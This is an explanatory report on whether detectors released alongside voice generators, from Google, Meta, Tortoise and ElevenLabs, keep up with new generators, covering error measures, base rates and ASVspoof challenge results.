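# Do detectors released with voice generators keep pace with spoofing attacks?

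## What does a synthetic-voice detector do, and how are its errors counted?

A synthetic-voice detector is a classifier that scores how likely it is that a machine produced the speech in a recording. Its uses include call centres, fraud investigation, forensics and the policing of social media. Some makers of voice generators also build a detector for their own generator's output, called a paired detector, and offer it as a safeguard. Meta built one for its speech model Voicebox. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, quotes the company as withholding the model and its code "because of the risks of misuse", and reports that Meta described its detection model as highly effective. However, a detector learns from examples of synthetic speech, and new generators keep appearing whose speech was not among those examples. Researchers call speech from such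 a generator an unseen attack.

### How machines produce speech

Voice generators include text-to-speech systems, which turn written text into speech, and voice conversion systems, which take a recording of one person and produce the same sentence in another person's voice.

Most text-to-speech systems work in stages. A text-processing stage works out how the written text should be spoken, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts an acoustic specification, a compact description of the sound. In many systems this is a mel spectrogram, which shows how much energy the speech has in each frequency band (usually 80 bands) over time. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform, typically 24,000 numbers for each second of sound.

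The most recent systems replace the chart with a string of discrete codes from a neural codec, a learned audio compressor. A language model of the type that writes text predicts the codes one after another, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. Engineers designed most of these codecs to compress ordinary audio, and King expects they may take over in internet calls and online video. Traces of a codec in a recording would then be weak evidence that the speech was synthetic.

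Voice conversion starts partway through this chain. An encoder extracts the linguistic content of the source recording and discards as much of the speaker's identity as it can. The later stages then rebuild the sentence in the target speaker's voice.

Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to generate speech that sounds like that person. Developers used to adjust the model with recordings of the target. Now they usually give a trained model a few seconds of the target's speech as a prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. VALL-E, trained on 50,000 hours of speech, needs a three-second prompt. King listened to the demonstration samples and found that VALL-E could not reproduce Scottish accents.

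Every waveform generator, whether vocoder or codec, leaves artefacts in the sound that people may not hear. Current detectors rely heavily on these artefacts, too heavily in King's view.

### Attacks on machines and attacks on listeners

A spoofing attack uses synthetic, converted or replayed speech to pass as someone else. The target may be a speaker verification system, which automatically checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. The system compares the new recording with one that person supplied at enrolment, computes a similarity score, and accepts the speaker if the score is high enough.

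Speaker verification works well against ordinary impostors but much less well against spoofed speech. *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022), the plan for a competition in spoofing-resistant verification, gives error rates for one widely used verifier, with the threshold set so that wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common. The verifier erred 0.83% of the time when the impostors were other people speaking naturally and 29.3% of the time when the speech was spoofed. It measures how closely a caller's voice resembles the customer's, and a clone reproduces that resemblance. Engineers therefore add a detector, which the speaker-verification literature calls a countermeasure, so that a caller has to sound human as well as sound like the customer. Some systems keep the two scores separate and others merge them.

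Synthetic speech can fool a machine without fooling a person. King recounts that early verifiers accepted synthetic voices that were poor by today's standards, because early speech synthesisers and verifiers relied on very similar statistical models.

Fraudsters have had convincing synthetic voices for some years. *Warning* (2023) recounts a case from 2019 in which the chief executive of a British firm transferred $220,000 after hearing a synthetic copy of his manager's voice. The same paper reports an experiment in which listeners had only a limited ability to tell synthetic speech from human speech, in both English and Mandarin. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that people can no longer tell the best synthetic speech from human speech. King writes more cautiously that it can "sometimes" deceive them.

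A voice login can compare a caller's voice with an enrolment recording and refuse entry. Someone who answers the telephone or hears a clip on social media usually can do neither. ASVspoof, a series of open competitions in spoofing detection that began in 2015, treats the two settings separately. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the two tracks of the fifth edition. In one, an attacker posts fake recordings of a victim online, perhaps after compression. In the other, an attacker injects synthetic speech into a telephone line to get past a speaker verifier.

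### From recording to verdict

Current detectors have two parts, a front end that extracts features from the sound and a classifier that turns the features into a score. For example, AASIST, a neural network that the ASVspoof organisers supplied as a baseline, takes in four seconds of audio as 64,000 raw numbers. An encoder converts these into features that describe how the frequencies in the sound change over time. Further layers relate the features across time and frequency, and a final layer reduces them to a single score.

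Other detectors begin with a spectrogram, or with related measurements that experts designed by hand. Many of the strongest now begin with a self-supervised speech model such as wav2vec 2.0. Developers train these models on large amounts of human speech without transcripts, hiding stretches of each recording and having the model predict them from the surrounding audio. The model's internal representation then holds a lot of information about how human speech behaves, so a fairly small classifier on top of it is often enough to tell real speech from synthetic.

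The classifier needs examples of both classes. The ASVspoof 5 training set contains about 19,000 clips of bona fide speech, meaning recordings of human speakers, and about 164,000 fakes from eight generation methods. Competitors usually add noise, echo and compression to copies of the training clips so that a bad telephone line does not lead the classifier to label real speech as fake. Many also run several detectors and average their scores.

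The detector's last step is to compare the clip's score with a threshold. In ASVspoof, a higher score means the clip is more likely to be human, and the system rejects any clip that scores below the threshold. Scores for human and synthetic speech overlap, so a higher threshold catches more synthetic speech but also rejects more human speech. King concludes that any workable threshold will label some genuine speech as fake.

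### Two errors with confusing names

A false positive is bona fide speech that a detector flags as synthetic. A missed fake is synthetic speech that it passes as bona fide. Papers from the ASVspoof community use nearly the opposite vocabulary, because bona fide speech is their positive class. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes this convention.

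| What the detector does | Everyday term | Term in ASVspoof papers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags human speech as synthetic | False positive | Miss |
| Passes synthetic speech as human | Missed fake, or false negative | False alarm |

A low "false alarm rate" in an ASVspoof paper therefore means that few fakes get through. It doesn't measure how often the detector labels a real person's voice as fake.

A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech. Commercial products balance these errors very differently, as Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* shows. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, ran 16 detectors on a mix of real recordings and modern voice clones. It scored each product at that product's default threshold, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper. Corsound AI flagged 1.0% of the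 real speech and missed 23.1% of the fakes, while Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of the real speech and missed 3.6% of the fakes. One open-source model flagged every clip and still scored 50% accuracy, because half of the clips were fake. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide. The figures near 99% that vendors advertise are an even worse one because, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, each vendor picks both the test set and the threshold.

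Researchers have mostly avoided the threshold problem by reporting the equal error rate, or EER. They adjust the threshold until the false positive rate equals the rate of missed fakes, and report that rate. An EER of 3% means that, at that threshold, the detector flags 3% of human speech and passes 3% of fakes. The EER is useful for comparing detectors, but finding the threshold requires knowing which clips are fake, and nobody who runs a detector on live calls knows that. The EER also treats the two errors as equally important, which is rarely true.

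### Costs and calibration

ASVspoof 5 therefore replaced the EER as its main measure with a detection cost, which adds the two error rates after giving one of them a weight:

cost = β × (share of human speech flagged) + (share of fakes passed)

The weight β is the penalty for flagging a real clip divided by the penalty for passing a fake, multiplied by the ratio of real clips to fake ones. The organisers set the penalty for flagging a real clip at 1 and for passing a fake at 10, and assumed that 5% of clips are fake. This gives β = (1/10) × (95/5) = 1.9. A missed fake carries ten times the penalty, but real clips are nineteen times as common, so the false-positive rate gets almost twice the weight of the rate of missed fakes. If 0.1% of clips were fake, the same penalties would give a β of about 100.

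The minimum cost is calculated with the best threshold for the test data, which the organisers find afterwards, while the actual cost uses a threshold fixed beforehand. A detector is well calibrated if its actual cost stays close to its minimum, because its scores then support a threshold chosen before anyone has seen the test data.

A detector can separate human from synthetic speech very well and still be badly calibrated. The preset threshold in ASVspoof 5, −log β or about −0.64, is right only if each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times better the clip fits human speech than synthetic speech. The organisers encouraged teams to submit such scores but did not require it. Entry T45 had the lowest minimum cost among detectors whose builders could use outside data, but its scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the threshold, so it accepted every clip, including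 the fakes. Entry T27, whose team had calibrated its scores, separated the two classes less well but made much better decisions at the preset threshold.

Wang and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper that converting T45's probability-like scores into log-odds with a one-line formula fixed most of the problem. This kind of fix can put the threshold in a sensible place, but because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, it doesn't help a detector that gives many fakes higher scores than real people.

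### When fakes are rare

Even a well-calibrated detector can produce alarms that are nearly always wrong. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls, 10 of which use a cloned voice, and its detector misses 3% of cloned calls and wrongly flags 3% of genuine ones. It will flag about 10 cloned calls and about 300 of the 9,990 genuine calls, so only about 3% of its roughly 310 alarms will be correct.

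When both error rates are 15%, the detector catches eight or nine of the clones and flags about 1,500 genuine callers. About one alarm in 177 is correct. The number of clones caught falls modestly, but staff now have five times as many innocent customers to deal with.

The share of alarms that are right depends mostly on the false-positive rate, because genuine calls far outnumber clones. A detector with Corsound AI's error rates in the Podonos test would catch only about 8 of the 10 clones, but it would produce about 100 false positives, so about 7% of its alarms would be right. That is more than double the share for the detector with 3% errors. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1%.

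*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions pass undisturbed. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3% when 0.1% of interactions are attacks, and to 0.9% when 0.01% are. The defence itself is unchanged, so its EER, like any measure that doesn't depend on how common attacks are, is the same in all three cases.

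How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking 300 customers to stop 10 fraudsters would be hard to defend, but making 300 short callbacks before large transfers might be worthwhile. Ho and colleagues also point out that checking only high-value requests raises the share of attacks among the calls checked, and so raises the share of alarms that are correct.

There are four kinds of safeguard to compare. Trained detectors analyze the audio for traces of synthesis and work without help from the generator's maker. Watermarks are inaudible signals added to the audio as it is generated, which a matching reader can find later. Signed provenance is a record attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was edited. Authentication checks the caller's identity without relying on the sound of the voice, for example through a callback to a known number or a question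 only the real person could answer. Such a question stopped an attempted impersonation of a Ferrari executive.

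## What happened to detectors built for one voice generator when the generator changed?

Few results on paired detectors have been published, and they are mixed. Google tested one detector on two later generators, and its accuracy fell sharply on one and barely changed on the other. Meta and the developer of Tortoise, an open-source generator, each reported perfect accuracy on their own system's speech, but neither reported a test on a later version. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, has the longest public record. It launched a detector in 2023, later warned users that it was unreliable on a new model, and by 2026 was calling it a legacy tool.

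Tortoise's developer and ElevenLabs released their detectors for anyone to run. Google and Meta described theirs in research papers, so the evidence on their detectors comes from the companies' own tests.

### One Google detector, three generators

AudioLM, which Google researchers presented in 2022, takes three seconds of a person talking and produces more speech in the same voice, with the same background sound. It works in three passes. The first predicts a sequence of codes that mostly represent the words and intonation. The second predicts codec codes that determine the voice and recording conditions, and the third adds finer codec codes that improve the sound quality. The decoder of SoundStream, a neural codec, then turns the codec codes into a waveform.

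In *AudioLM*, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to judge whether each of 100 ten-second clips contained synthetic speech. Half were human recordings, and half opened with human speech followed by seven seconds of synthetic speech. The raters were right in 51.2% of their 1,000 judgements, which is statistically no better than guessing. Borsos and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a detector.

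The detector is a small neural network that classifies one second of sound from its spectrogram. For a longer clip, it classifies a one-second window every quarter of a second and averages the results. Borsos and colleagues trained it on human recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and on AudioLM's continuations of recordings from the same corpus.

Borsos and colleagues first trained a network to distinguish AudioLM speech from ordinary recordings, and it soon reached 100% accuracy. This comparison was too easy because only the AudioLM speech had passed through the SoundStream codec, so the network could have succeeded by recognising the codec without learning anything about AudioLM. They therefore passed the human recordings through SoundStream as well. On this fairer test, with equal numbers of human and synthetic clips, the detector got 98.6% right. They reported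 no results for noisy recordings, telephone audio or other codecs.

The next generator was SPEAR-TTS, a text-to-speech system that can imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Kharitonov, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Read and Prompt*, built it by extending AudioLM, and they ran the existing AudioLM detector on its speech instead of training a new one. They made two clips from each recording in one part of LibriSpeech, one of SPEAR-TTS reading the text aloud and one of the human recording after a pass through the codec. The detector labelled 82.5% of the clips correctly, so its error rate rose from 1.4% to 17.5%.

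Kharitonov and colleagues nonetheless described the speech as "reliably detected". They expected better results from a detector trained directly on SPEAR-TTS speech, and mentioned watermarking as another future approach. Retraining probably would help, since the same network had learned to detect AudioLM's speech very well. But each new generator requires retraining, and until then the old detector is wrong about roughly one clip in six.

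The fall from 98.6% to 82.5% can't be attributed to the new generator alone, because the codec changed too. AudioLM describes each instant of sound with 12 layers of codes, at 6,000 bits per second, while SPEAR-TTS uses a much coarser description of three layers, at 1,500 bits per second. The human clips in the SPEAR-TTS test also went through the coarser codec, so both the human and the synthetic speech differed from what the detector had learned. The detector may have flagged some human recordings as synthetic because the compression was unfamiliar. Kharitonov and colleagues published only the overall accuracy, which doesn't separate false positives from missed fakes. The material also differed, since AudioLM had continued human recordings and SPEAR-TTS read whole sentences from text.

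SoundStorm, Google's third generator in this line, is a partial test of whether a detector still works after the generator changes. It replaces AudioLM's second and third passes with a network that predicts many codec codes at once, which makes that part about a hundred times faster. It keeps the 12-layer, 6,000-bit setting. Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues (2023) reported in *SoundStorm* that a dedicated classifier detected the generator's speech with 98.5% accuracy, "using the same classifier" as in the AudioLM work.

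They didn't say whether they had retrained the detector. If they hadn't, it still worked when the codes were predicted in a new way and the codec's settings stayed the same, which makes the coarser codec the most likely cause of the trouble with SPEAR-TTS. If they had, the 98.5% shows only that the same network design can learn to detect a new generator when trained on examples. In either case, the original 98.6% would have been a poor predictor of the detector's performance on SPEAR-TTS.

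### What Voicebox's 100% measured

Meta's Voicebox generates speech to fill a gap in a recording. It uses the rest of the recording and a transcript of the whole sentence to match the voice and background on either side of the gap. The result is an edited recording if the gap covers a few words, and close to ordinary text-to-speech if it covers nearly the whole clip.

Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) modelled their *Voicebox* detector on the SPEAR-TTS detector. It too is a small network that moves along the clip in quarter-second steps and averages its scores. They trained it on about 100 hours of audiobook recordings and Voicebox versions of the same recordings, in which the model had replaced 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech sounds. They tested it on LibriSpeech.

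They compared Voicebox speech with the original human recordings and, separately, with versions of those recordings that they had converted into mel spectrograms and back into sound with HiFi-GAN, a vocoder. They did this conversion so that both the human and the synthetic clips carried a vocoder's traces.

| Share of speech replaced | Accuracy against original recordings | Accuracy against re-vocoded recordings | Synthetic clips caught (re-vocoded test) | Human clips flagged (re-vocoded test) |
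|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% | 68.0% | about 27% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% | 83.1% | about 21% |
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% | 94.2% | about 13% |

The last column follows from the precision and recall that Le and colleagues published, given equal numbers of human and synthetic clips.

The 100% figures have little to do with Voicebox. Le and colleagues found that a model can just as easily separate original recordings from the same recordings passed through the vocoder, without using Voicebox. They concluded that the model was most likely recognising the vocoder's artefacts. The 100% figures therefore show that the detector can tell whether a clip has been through a vocoder. That is a useful clue only as long as human speech isn't passed through a vocoder and Voicebox keeps its current one.

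Either condition could fail. Someone with access to the generator could attach a different vocoder, and Le and colleagues did not test the detector on that case. Human speech could also come to carry vocoder traces, for example if a noise-removal tool rebuilt recordings with a vocoder. Even the best of the three results on re-vocoded human speech includes false positives on about one clip in eight. King expects neural codecs to spread to internet calls, which would create the same problem for detecting generators that use codecs.

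Le and colleagues attributed the weaker results at 30% and 50% partly to the averaging. When Voicebox has replaced less than half of a clip, most of the one-second windows contain human speech and lower the average. A detector that looked for the most suspicious stretch of each clip might do better, although a long human recording would give it more chances to raise a false alarm. The detector's worst results, at 30%, matter in practice because Voicebox can be used to edit recordings. Meta AI advertised that a speaker could replace misspoken words without recording the whole speech again, but the same function could put a false word into a genuine recording.

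Meta withheld the Voicebox model and its code, so outsiders had no copy to misuse or modify. This protected the public far more directly than the detector did, but it also meant nobody outside Meta could test the detector on a modified Voicebox.

### Tortoise, a generator released with its detector

James Betker built the text-to-speech model Tortoise alone on a computer costing about $15,000, and put the trained model online in 2022 for anyone to download. It imitates a voice from a few clips of about ten seconds each. In the notes to *TorToiSe* (2022), Betker wrote that he had worried about whether the project was ethical, and gave five reasons for going ahead. Two were that most people would not be fooled by its imitations of public figures and that the release included a separate classifier, Tortoise-detect. Betker did not release the details of how to train the generator.

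A user runs a short script on a clip and gets the likelihood that Tortoise produced it. Betker claimed 100% accuracy on the clips in two folders that came with the software, one of results and one of voices, but didn't say whether the classifier was trained on them. Perfect accuracy on clips the developer already had is a basic check that the tool works, and it gives little idea of how often the tool would wrongly flag a stranger's voicemail. Betker told users to treat the result as a "strong signal" and warned that people could fool the classifier and that false positives were possible.

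Open release makes detection harder in several ways. Because Tortoise produces a different result on each run, a forger can generate a sentence many times, run the detector on each version and keep one that passes. This takes no technical skill beyond using the two scripts. A May 2022 update also let users run the software with their own trained models, and Betker's accuracy figure doesn't cover speech from those. Tortoise's vocoder, UnivNet, came from another research group that had published it openly. If Betker's classifier relied on vocoder artefacts as Meta's did, it might flag speech from other generators that use UnivNet and miss Tortoise speech that someone had put through a different vocoder, but Betker published nothing that would settle this.

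Openness also has a benefit. Unlike with Voicebox, anyone who doubts the 100% figure can generate thousands of clips, measure the errors and train a better detector on them.

### ElevenLabs from launch to legacy

ElevenLabs was in a much better position than Betker to keep a detector current. Its customers generate speech through the company's own service, so they cannot change the model or its vocoder. The company also knows about each of its new models before anyone else and can generate as many training examples as it likes from them.

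In 2023 ElevenLabs put its AI Speech Classifier online, a free tool that estimated whether ElevenLabs had generated an uploaded clip. At launch, the company claimed an accuracy above 99% for unmodified audio and above 90% for audio that had been through a codec or had reverb added. It warned that further processing would lower accuracy and that extra audio tracks, such as background music, would also affect the result. It didn't say what clips it had tested, where it had set the threshold or how often the tool flagged human speech.

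Barrington, Barua and colleagues (2023) reported the first independent test in *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*. They ran the tool on 50 human clips and 50 ElevenLabs clips, all with added noise and varying degrees of compression. It classified all 100 correctly, which was better than ElevenLabs had promised for altered audio. The researchers' own detector averaged 95.8% on such material. The test was small, though. A detector that wrongly flagged 6% of human clips would still have about a one in twenty chance of classifying 50 of them without a mistake.

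Barrington and colleagues then tried the tool on synthetic speech from Uberduck, a competing commercial service, and WaveFake, a research collection of speech from several vocoders. The tool misclassified this speech, although they gave no error rates. In a narrow sense it worked as intended, since ElevenLabs had not made those clips. But someone who uploads a suspicious voicemail usually wants to know whether the caller was human, which a negative result from this tool does not establish.

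At the launch, ElevenLabs acknowledged that its detector missed speech from many other generators and said it hoped to extend the tool to them. But according to NPR's April 2024 report *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio*, the company's website had once claimed that the tool detected other providers' audio. The claim was no longer on the site by the time of the report, which added that independent research had shown poor results.

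A developer who has examples from several sources can train one detector to cover them all. Barrington and colleagues trained detectors on synthetic copies of one woman's voice from ElevenLabs, Uberduck and WaveFake. With their best set of features and a simple classifier, the equal error rate was 0.0% for ElevenLabs alone, 0.1% for Uberduck alone and 3.3% for WaveFake alone. A detector trained on all three had an error rate of 3.6%, only slightly above the rate for the hardest source. Adding noise and compression had a larger effect than adding sources, raising the combined rate to 13.2%, which was again close to the rate for WaveFake alone under the same conditions. All the test speech came from sources used in training, so these figures don't apply to a generator that appears later.

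ElevenLabs' own figures became less impressive. A later documentation page, ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier*, lists 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified audio. This means that 99% of the clips the tool flags came from ElevenLabs, but it misses one in five ElevenLabs clips.

Precision of 99% and recall of 80% are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of over 99% that the company claimed at launch. If half the test clips came from ElevenLabs, these figures would give an accuracy of about 90%. Accuracy would reach 99% only if fewer than one clip in twenty came from ElevenLabs. The company described no test set for either claim, so the difference could reflect newer models that were harder to detect, a stricter threshold or a different set of clips.

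The tool's precision would also fall if ElevenLabs clips were rare among the uploads, as cloned calls are in the call-centre example. If the test used equal numbers of ElevenLabs and other clips, the tool wrongly flags about 0.8% of the other clips. At that rate, only about one flag in eleven would be correct if 10 of 10,000 uploads were ElevenLabs clips.

The clearest failure involved ElevenLabs' new model, Eleven v3. By August 2025, the web page for the company's *AI Speech Classifier* carried a notice that the tool did not reliably classify audio from that model. The notice gave no error rate and asked people to report content that worried them. ElevenLabs deserves some credit for disclosing the problem on the page where people used the tool. But it had released the model to the public while its detector was unreliable on it, even though it controlled the model and could generate unlimited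 examples. The page also stated that the tool used only the first minute of an upload, so the tool would miss a synthetic passage later in a long recording.

As of 2026, ElevenLabs describes the classifier as a legacy tool that works only on speech from the company's older text-to-speech models. The company now relies mainly on a watermark that it adds when it generates the audio. Its current checker, the Audio Detector, looks for the watermark and runs the old classifier only if it finds none.

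This arrangement may miss some clips from newer models. According to ElevenLabs' help page *Audio Detector*, the company is introducing the watermark in phases, starting with all text-to-speech by free users and some other customers. The first check would miss a clip from a newer model that the watermark doesn't yet cover, and the classifier that runs next was built for older models. The detector could then wrongly report that ElevenLabs didn't make the clip.

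Google, OpenAI and Meta also offer public checkers that read their own watermarks, according to a 2026 overview of AI-generated media by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The EBU notes that OpenAI's checker would miss material from models that predate the watermark. ElevenLabs' old classifier instead misses audio from newer models, and the company still runs it because it can detect audio from older ones.

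### Changing one thing at a time

Each of these cases mixes several changes. With SPEAR-TTS, both the system and the codec setting were new, and ElevenLabs has published little about how v3 differs from earlier versions. In a cleaner experiment, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the generator's design fixed and varied one detail of its training at a time (*Spoofing attack augmentation*).

Their generator was VITS, a text-to-speech model that converts text to a waveform in one network, without a separate vocoder. They trained four versions of it on VCTK, a corpus of clean recordings by about 100 English speakers. The second differed from the first only in using 40 frequency bands in its spectrograms instead of 80. For the third, they used a different set of VCTK recordings of the same size. The fourth differed from the first only in its random seed, which determines the network's initial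 random values. A developer who ran the same training program twice would usually get two models that differ in this way.

Ge and colleagues then trained three kinds of detector (AASIST, RawNet2 and SSL-AASIST) on speech from each version and tested them on all the others. AASIST and RawNet2 work from the raw waveform. SSL-AASIST feeds AASIST the output of a self-supervised speech model pretrained on 437,000 hours of human speech in 128 languages. The table gives the equal error rates of detectors trained on the first version of VITS.

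| Speech used in the test | RawNet2 | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version as in training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 frequency bands | 6.27% | 0.50% | 0.07% |
| Different training recordings | 8.50% | 2.43% | 0.03% |
| New random seed | 7.93% | 1.20% | 0% |

The detector RawNet2 made no errors on the version of the generator it was trained on, but its error rate rose to nearly 8% when the generator was retrained with a new random seed. When RawNet2 was trained on the new-seed version and tested on the original, its error rate was 12.6%. Its highest error rate was 18%, when it was trained on the 40-band version and tested on the version trained on different recordings. Ge and colleagues observed that some detectors respond to a retrained copy of a generator as though it were an entirely different attack.

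The error rates of the two stronger detectors rose much less. AASIST's never went above 2.43% in any combination, and SSL-AASIST's never went above 2.8%. So the experiment shows that one design failed when the generator was retrained, not that detectors in general do. All three had started with 0% error on the original version, so a perfect score there didn't reveal the problem.

Changes that users can make without retraining the generator had less effect. VITS adds random variation to the sound and timing of its speech, and users can adjust the amount. When Ge and colleagues did this with the first version, all three detectors trained on that version stayed below 1%.

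They also tested a remedy, training each detector on three versions of VITS and testing it on the one left out. When that was the original version, AASIST and SSL-AASIST made no errors, and RawNet2's error rate was 2.2%, down from between 6% and 13% when it was trained on just one of the other three. But RawNet2 did slightly worse on the 40-band version, which was in its training data. Its error rate there was 2.93%, up from 0.03% when it was trained on that version alone.

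A maker could adopt this remedy with little extra work, since it already has the training program. Before release, it could produce several variants of its generator and train the detector on all of them. The results should be especially encouraging for the maker of an open generator, whose users may retrain it. But Ge and colleagues studied only one generator, on clean speech, and all the variants shared the same design. They left open whether the extra variety also helps against a generator of a different design. A detector could also do worse than these equal error rates suggest if it kept the threshold its maker chose for the original version of the generator.

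Google's and Meta's paired detectors were small networks, each trained on one generator. Neither company published a test of its detector on a retrained copy of that generator, so the detectors might have behaved like RawNet2 or like AASIST. The companies could have found out which by running Ge and colleagues' test before release.

### Updating a detector after the fact

A detector's developer can also wait for a new generator and then retrain on its speech. NPR's 2024 report gives a small example of how this can go. NPR cloned the voices of three of its reporters with PlayHT, a commercial service that said its own detector was still in development. It sent 84 clips, about half of them clones, to three companies that sell detectors for speech from any source. Pindrop Security's tool got three clips wrong and AI Voice Detector's got 20 wrong. AI or Not's tool got about half wrong and missed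 most of the clones.

AI or Not updated its model only after NPR told the company which generator had made the clones, information a fraudster would not have given. The new version caught most of the clones but also flagged more of the reporters' real voices as synthetic. The test was small, and NPR called it anecdotal.

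## How have detectors fared against unseen attacks in the ASVspoof challenges?

NPR told AI or Not which generator had made the clones, which let the company retrain its detector. Entrants in the ASVspoof challenges aren't told which generators made the test attacks. Since 2015 the organisers have tested detectors on attacks left out of the training data. The best detectors have handled most of these attacks well when the human recordings in the test resembled those in training, but error rates rose sharply when the recordings came from a different source, even on old and fairly crude fakes.

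### How the contest works

For each edition, the organisers gather recordings of human speakers, and speech researchers contribute fakes in those speakers' voices. The organisers divide the clips into a training set, a development set for tuning and an evaluation set, with different speakers in each. Some or all of the attacks in the evaluation set are absent from the other two sets. Teams receive the evaluation clips without labels and return a score for each one. Because the organisers choose these clips and calculate the error rates, entrants can't pick a test that favours their own detectors.

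An attack can be new in this sense and still closely resemble the training attacks, for example by using the same vocoder. The results below depend heavily on how much the new attacks differed from those in training.

ASVspoof 5 had two sets of rules. In the closed condition, teams could train a detector only on speech the organisers supplied. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and pretrained speech models, provided none of this material overlapped with the speakers or recordings behind the evaluation set. This restriction ruled out some popular models, including any trained on the audiobook collection Libri-Light, which shares speakers with the evaluation set.

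The closed condition allows a fair comparison between designs. The open condition is closer to real life, where attackers and defenders use whatever is publicly available, but it is a less strict test of unseen attacks. The overlap rule covers speakers and recordings but not synthesis methods, so a team could have trained on fakes it made with the same public tool that produced one of the test attacks.

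Of the two tracks in ASVspoof 5, Track 1 tested detectors alone and Track 2 tested detectors joined to speaker verification.

### 2015: one attack accounted for most of the gap

The first edition used ten attacks, five of them in the training data and five only in the evaluation set. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015), in *ASVspoof 2015*, reported that the 16 entries had an average EER of 3.3% on the familiar attacks and 9.3% on the new ones. The lowest EERs were 0.003% on familiar attacks and 2.013% on new ones, achieved by different detectors. EERs also differed greatly among the new attacks, which the averages do not show.

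A longer paper on the same contest, *ASVspoof* by Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues, separately reports the EERs of the four best entries against the hardest attack, a text-to-speech program called MaryTTS.

| Entry | Five familiar attacks | Four other new attacks | MaryTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41% | 0.39% | 8.5% |
| B | 0.01% | 0.01% | 19.6% |
| C | 0.06% | 0.10% | 24.6% |
| D | 0.003% | 0.003% | 26.1% |

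These detectors had almost no trouble with four of the five new attacks. All four used a vocoder called STRAIGHT, as did four of the five attacks in the training data. The fifth new attack, MaryTTS, uses no vocoder. It cuts recordings of the target speaker into short pieces and joins them in a new order, so nearly all of the resulting waveform is human speech. A detector that had learned to recognise vocoders would find few signs of one there. In a test with 100 native English speakers, an automatic detector beat the listeners on every attack except MaryTTS, so people seem to listen for something else.

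Within about a year, other researchers found acoustic features that cut the EER on MaryTTS to about 1%. By then the dataset was public and researchers knew which attack to work on, whereas a fraudster's method would not be public.

### 2019: neural generators, and training data to match

The 2017 edition dealt only with replayed recordings. In 2019 the organisers returned to synthetic speech, and many of the fakes were made with neural networks. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an evaluation set with 13 attacks, 11 of which were absent from the training data. The winning team merged the scores of seven neural networks and reached an EER of 0.22%, compared with 1.86% for the runner-up. Very few of the 48 teams got below 5%, and many were between 5% and 10%.

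The organisers' later analysis, *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), groups the attacks by how much they had in common with the training data. The five best entries detected wholly new attacks about as well as familiar ones. Their results varied much more on attacks that shared either the acoustic model or the waveform generator with a training attack, but not both. This is the reverse of what one would expect, and a single attack, A17, explains most of it.

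A17 is a voice conversion system that alters the waveform of the source recording directly. Like MaryTTS, it keeps much of a human recording in the fake, so a detector that looks for traces of a waveform generator has fewer traces to find. However, A17 impersonated speakers poorly. It raised the speaker verifier's EER only from 2.5% to 3.9%, while some attacks that were easier to detect fooled the verifier far more often.

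The organisers concluded from the 2015 and 2019 results that detection had kept pace with speech synthesis, since error rates were similar even though the fakes had become much better. But they warned that the two datasets differ in too many ways for a close comparison. Entrants in 2019 also had new training data, including fakes made with WaveNet, an early neural waveform generator.

The comparison therefore applies only to detectors retrained for each edition. It does not show how a 2015 detector would have performed against the 2019 fakes.

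### 2021: unfamiliar human speech

In 2021 the organisers supplied no new training data, so teams trained on the clean 2019 recordings and were tested on telephone speech, compressed files and speech from new sources. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that telephone transmission reduced detection performance only modestly. The best entry had an EER of 1.32% on the 2019 attacks after they had passed through real telephone and internet-call systems.

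Results were very different on the task that imitated audio posted online, which used more than 100 attack algorithms and several kinds of file compression. During the contest, teams could test their detectors on a small progress set, where 23 of 33 entries had EERs below 10% and the best was below 1%. On the final evaluation set, every entry's EER was above 15%.

Two possible causes were the many new fakes in the evaluation set and its human speech from two collections that the contest had never used before. Liu and colleagues separated their effects by testing the best entry with human recordings from one source at a time. With only the familiar source, its EER on fakes from the new collections was 0.60%. With human recordings from one of the new collections, its EER against all the fakes was 23.4%, and with the other it was 17.0%. The detector had been giving unfamiliar people low scores,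 as though their speech were synthetic.

Silence was probably part of the problem. The familiar human recordings had long pauses at the start and end, which text-to-speech systems did not reproduce. Liu and colleagues tried a crude test that scored each uncompressed clip only by the proportion of it that was silent. This separated the familiar human recordings from the new fakes with an EER of 9.2%. When the test compared human recordings from the 2020 collection with all the fakes, the EER was 51%, no better than chance. When the organisers cut the silences out of the clips, the leading detectors did substantially worse, especially on text-to-speech.

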